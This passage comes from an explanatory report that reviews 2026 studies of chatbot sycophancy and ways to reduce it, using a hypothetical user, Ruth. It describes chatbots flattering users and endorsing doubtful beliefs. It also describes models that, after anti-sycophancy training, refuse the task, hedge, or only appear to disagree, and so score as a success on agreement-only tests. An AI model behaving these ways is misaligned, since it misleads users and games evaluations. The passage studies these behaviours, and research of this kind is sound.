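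*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tests the proposal more closely, in five studies with 3,075 people. The studies compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Some also included a challenging chatbot that questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

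In the longest study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these chatbots over three weeks or used no chatbot. The conversations were about things people had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. In another experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral chatbot did.

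These results count against the proposal, because if affirming and neutral replies leave people about equally certain, replacing one with the other won't change beliefs much. They also cast some doubt on the rough estimate, taken from political chats, that affirmation accounts for about half of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. Neither result rules out a small effect, though. If the 1,099 people were in two equal groups, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a *d* of 0.17 and could easily have missed anything much smaller. The experiment also measured blame and perspective-taking, which aren't the same as feeling in the right.

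The neutral chatbot had clearer benefits for people's relationships. After three weeks, its users were more satisfied with their social interactions than users of the sycophantic chatbot (5.70 compared with 5.51 out of 7), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In another of the studies, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). A neutral reply might therefore help Ruth mainly by leaving her with a reason to talk to someone else, who may know more about her office than the chatbot does.

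In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people found the rule about twice as often when the chatbot gave them randomly chosen examples as when it gave them examples that contradicted their guess. This suggests that a chatbot shouldn't just switch to arguing against the user. But the chatbot in the puzzle had true examples to offer, while Ruth's chatbot has only her story, so any other perspective it offers is a guess. Good questions have an advantage because they can lead her to look for real evidence.

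None of these experiments tested a chatbot that mainly asks questions. The four-arm experiment described earlier would help, because its neutral chatbot asks about the user's belief and summarizes the answers. If a fifth arm received replies that include the missing perspective, the team could compare both kinds of reply against adding a caveat.

### The cost in user preference

Many users would notice the change and dislike it. In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without being told which was which, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

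In a similar pattern, another 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and for recognizing their strengths (*d* = 0.73), but not clearly higher for information (*d* = 0.07). The neutral chatbot's disadvantage therefore seems to come from people feeling less understood, and a company might be able to avoid some of it. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a model write a reply and then removing any validating language in a second step, which may have made it colder than necessary. All the rewrites for Ruth keep "That sounds hurtful", which expresses sympathy without endorsing her theory. The study can't show how many people would have chosen a chatbot that replied this way.

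Letting users pick a style would not solve the problem, since most would probably pick the affirming one. But the two banner caveats about sycophancy also made people less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, and did not clearly change their beliefs.

### Turning statements into questions

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found an instruction that works better than telling a model not to be sycophantic. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions that reasonable people could disagree about, and reworded each as statements, beliefs and convictions. Three models answered every version, and two models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

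Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to the other versions scored higher by 24 percentage points of the scale, and scores rose as the user sounded more certain. The researchers then had the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering. For example, Ruth's "I'm convinced my colleague left me off on purpose" might become "Was the missing invitation deliberate?"

| What happens to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy (lower is better) |
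|---|---|
| The model answers it | 1.13 |
| The model answers it, with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turns it into a question and answers that | 0.16 |
| One model turns it into a question and another answers that | −0.55 |

The estimates come from a statistical model and aren't points on the 15-point scale, but both kinds of rephrasing worked better than the direct instruction. Using two AI models probably works best because the one that answers isn't told how certain the user was. In a real chat, that model might also not get details that matter, such as the curt email.

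These results are about replies, not people's beliefs. The questions had no correct answers, so a less sycophantic reply was not necessarily more accurate. The researchers also tested only single messages written by a model, while Ruth's chat builds up over several turns.

*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, advises users to phrase their messages as questions. A company could turn that advice into a caveat with a concrete step, such as "You'll get a more balanced answer if you ask me whether it was deliberate." The company should still check whether users' decisions improve, because when Koyuturk and colleagues trained people to write less leading prompts, the chatbot's replies changed but people's final rankings did not clearly get better.

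*SWAY* (2026) reports that a direct instruction meant to reduce sycophancy either made no difference or increased it in some models. Asking the models to consider what-if alternatives before answering brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them. But Claude Haiku, which already leaned slightly against the user, leaned much further against the user after doing this. A company therefore needs to test any such instruction on its own model.

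### Whether warmth is the problem

Companies often train chatbots to sound warm, which may make them agree with users more. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite the replies in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five other models on the results. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Ruth's messages combine hurt feelings with a belief that may be false.

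When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates changed little or fell. This suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained models on similar conversations without changing the tone, and the models still got worse. A small Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65%, whether the replies in the training conversations were warm or unchanged. They attribute the decline to the mismatch between casual training conversations and factual tests.

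Both findings could be right, because the experiments used different models and amounts of training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran their cold-style comparison only on larger models, and Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations. Extra training of any kind may harm small models more than large ones.

Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support and firm ones where users tend to be wrong. On their sycophancy test, this raised the Llama model's share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%, a large relative improvement that still left more than 90% of its answers sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but leave open whether it would work.

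### When less agreement is no improvement

A model can stop agreeing with users without becoming more helpful. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested a training method in which the prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behavior. This is meant to make the model link the behavior to the request and stop doing it when nobody asks. The researchers used arithmetic problems in which the user gives a wrong answer.

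With the request placed after the user's message, sycophantic agreement fell by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 points with some wordings. But the model both rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one less than 0.6% of the time. It usually refused the task, avoided committing to an answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's answer. Ruth's chatbot could do the same by replying "I can't judge other people's intentions" to everything. Such replies would count as a success in a test that measured only agreement, but not under a reward based on what the reader ends up believing.

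Training a chatbot to resist objections can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between dropping a right answer because the user objects without evidence and correcting a wrong one in response to good evidence. Training one model to resist objections on a fact-checking task reduced how often it dropped right answers by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced how often the model corrected wrong ones, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when it came as the user's own claim.

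Training the same model for both goals fixed most of this on that task. The model gave in to objections 26.4 points less often than before training and responded to evidence slightly more often. Across four models and four sets of questions, though, joint training failed to improve on both goals in 7 of 16 cases.

Those were small models, but newer commercial ones show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models changed an answer when a user or a reliable source contradicted it. Claude Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's answer 21% of the time compared with 78%, but it also adopted the reliable source's answer far less often, 27% of the time compared with 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the source's was right. Prompts against sycophancy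 also made models less responsive to reliable sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user.

Suppose Ruth finds a message in which her colleague admits to leaving her off the invitation list on purpose. A chatbot trained only to disagree with her might still suggest that the colleague used an old list. Testing the chatbot on the pairs of written cases described in the section on testing, one with an admission and one without, would reveal this problem.

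### Why some caveats should stay

Rewriting the reply cannot reveal what Ruth's colleague intended. A reply that lists a hostile explanation and an innocent one may suggest that they are equally likely, which would mislead her if the evidence strongly favored one. The chatbot still needs hedges to show how well the evidence supports each explanation, and it should say when it has heard only one side. Companies also have to show the notices that the law requires, however good the replies are.

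Some users want comfort and have no claim to examine. Dubois and colleagues warn that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could make a chatbot seem less empathetic where emotional support is appropriate, and suggest exceptions for those conversations. If Ruth writes only that she feels left out, she doesn't need a warning or a list of other explanations, because how she feels isn't in dispute. Once she asks for help with a formal complaint, a mistake could hurt someone else, so the chatbot should raise the other explanation before drafting anything.
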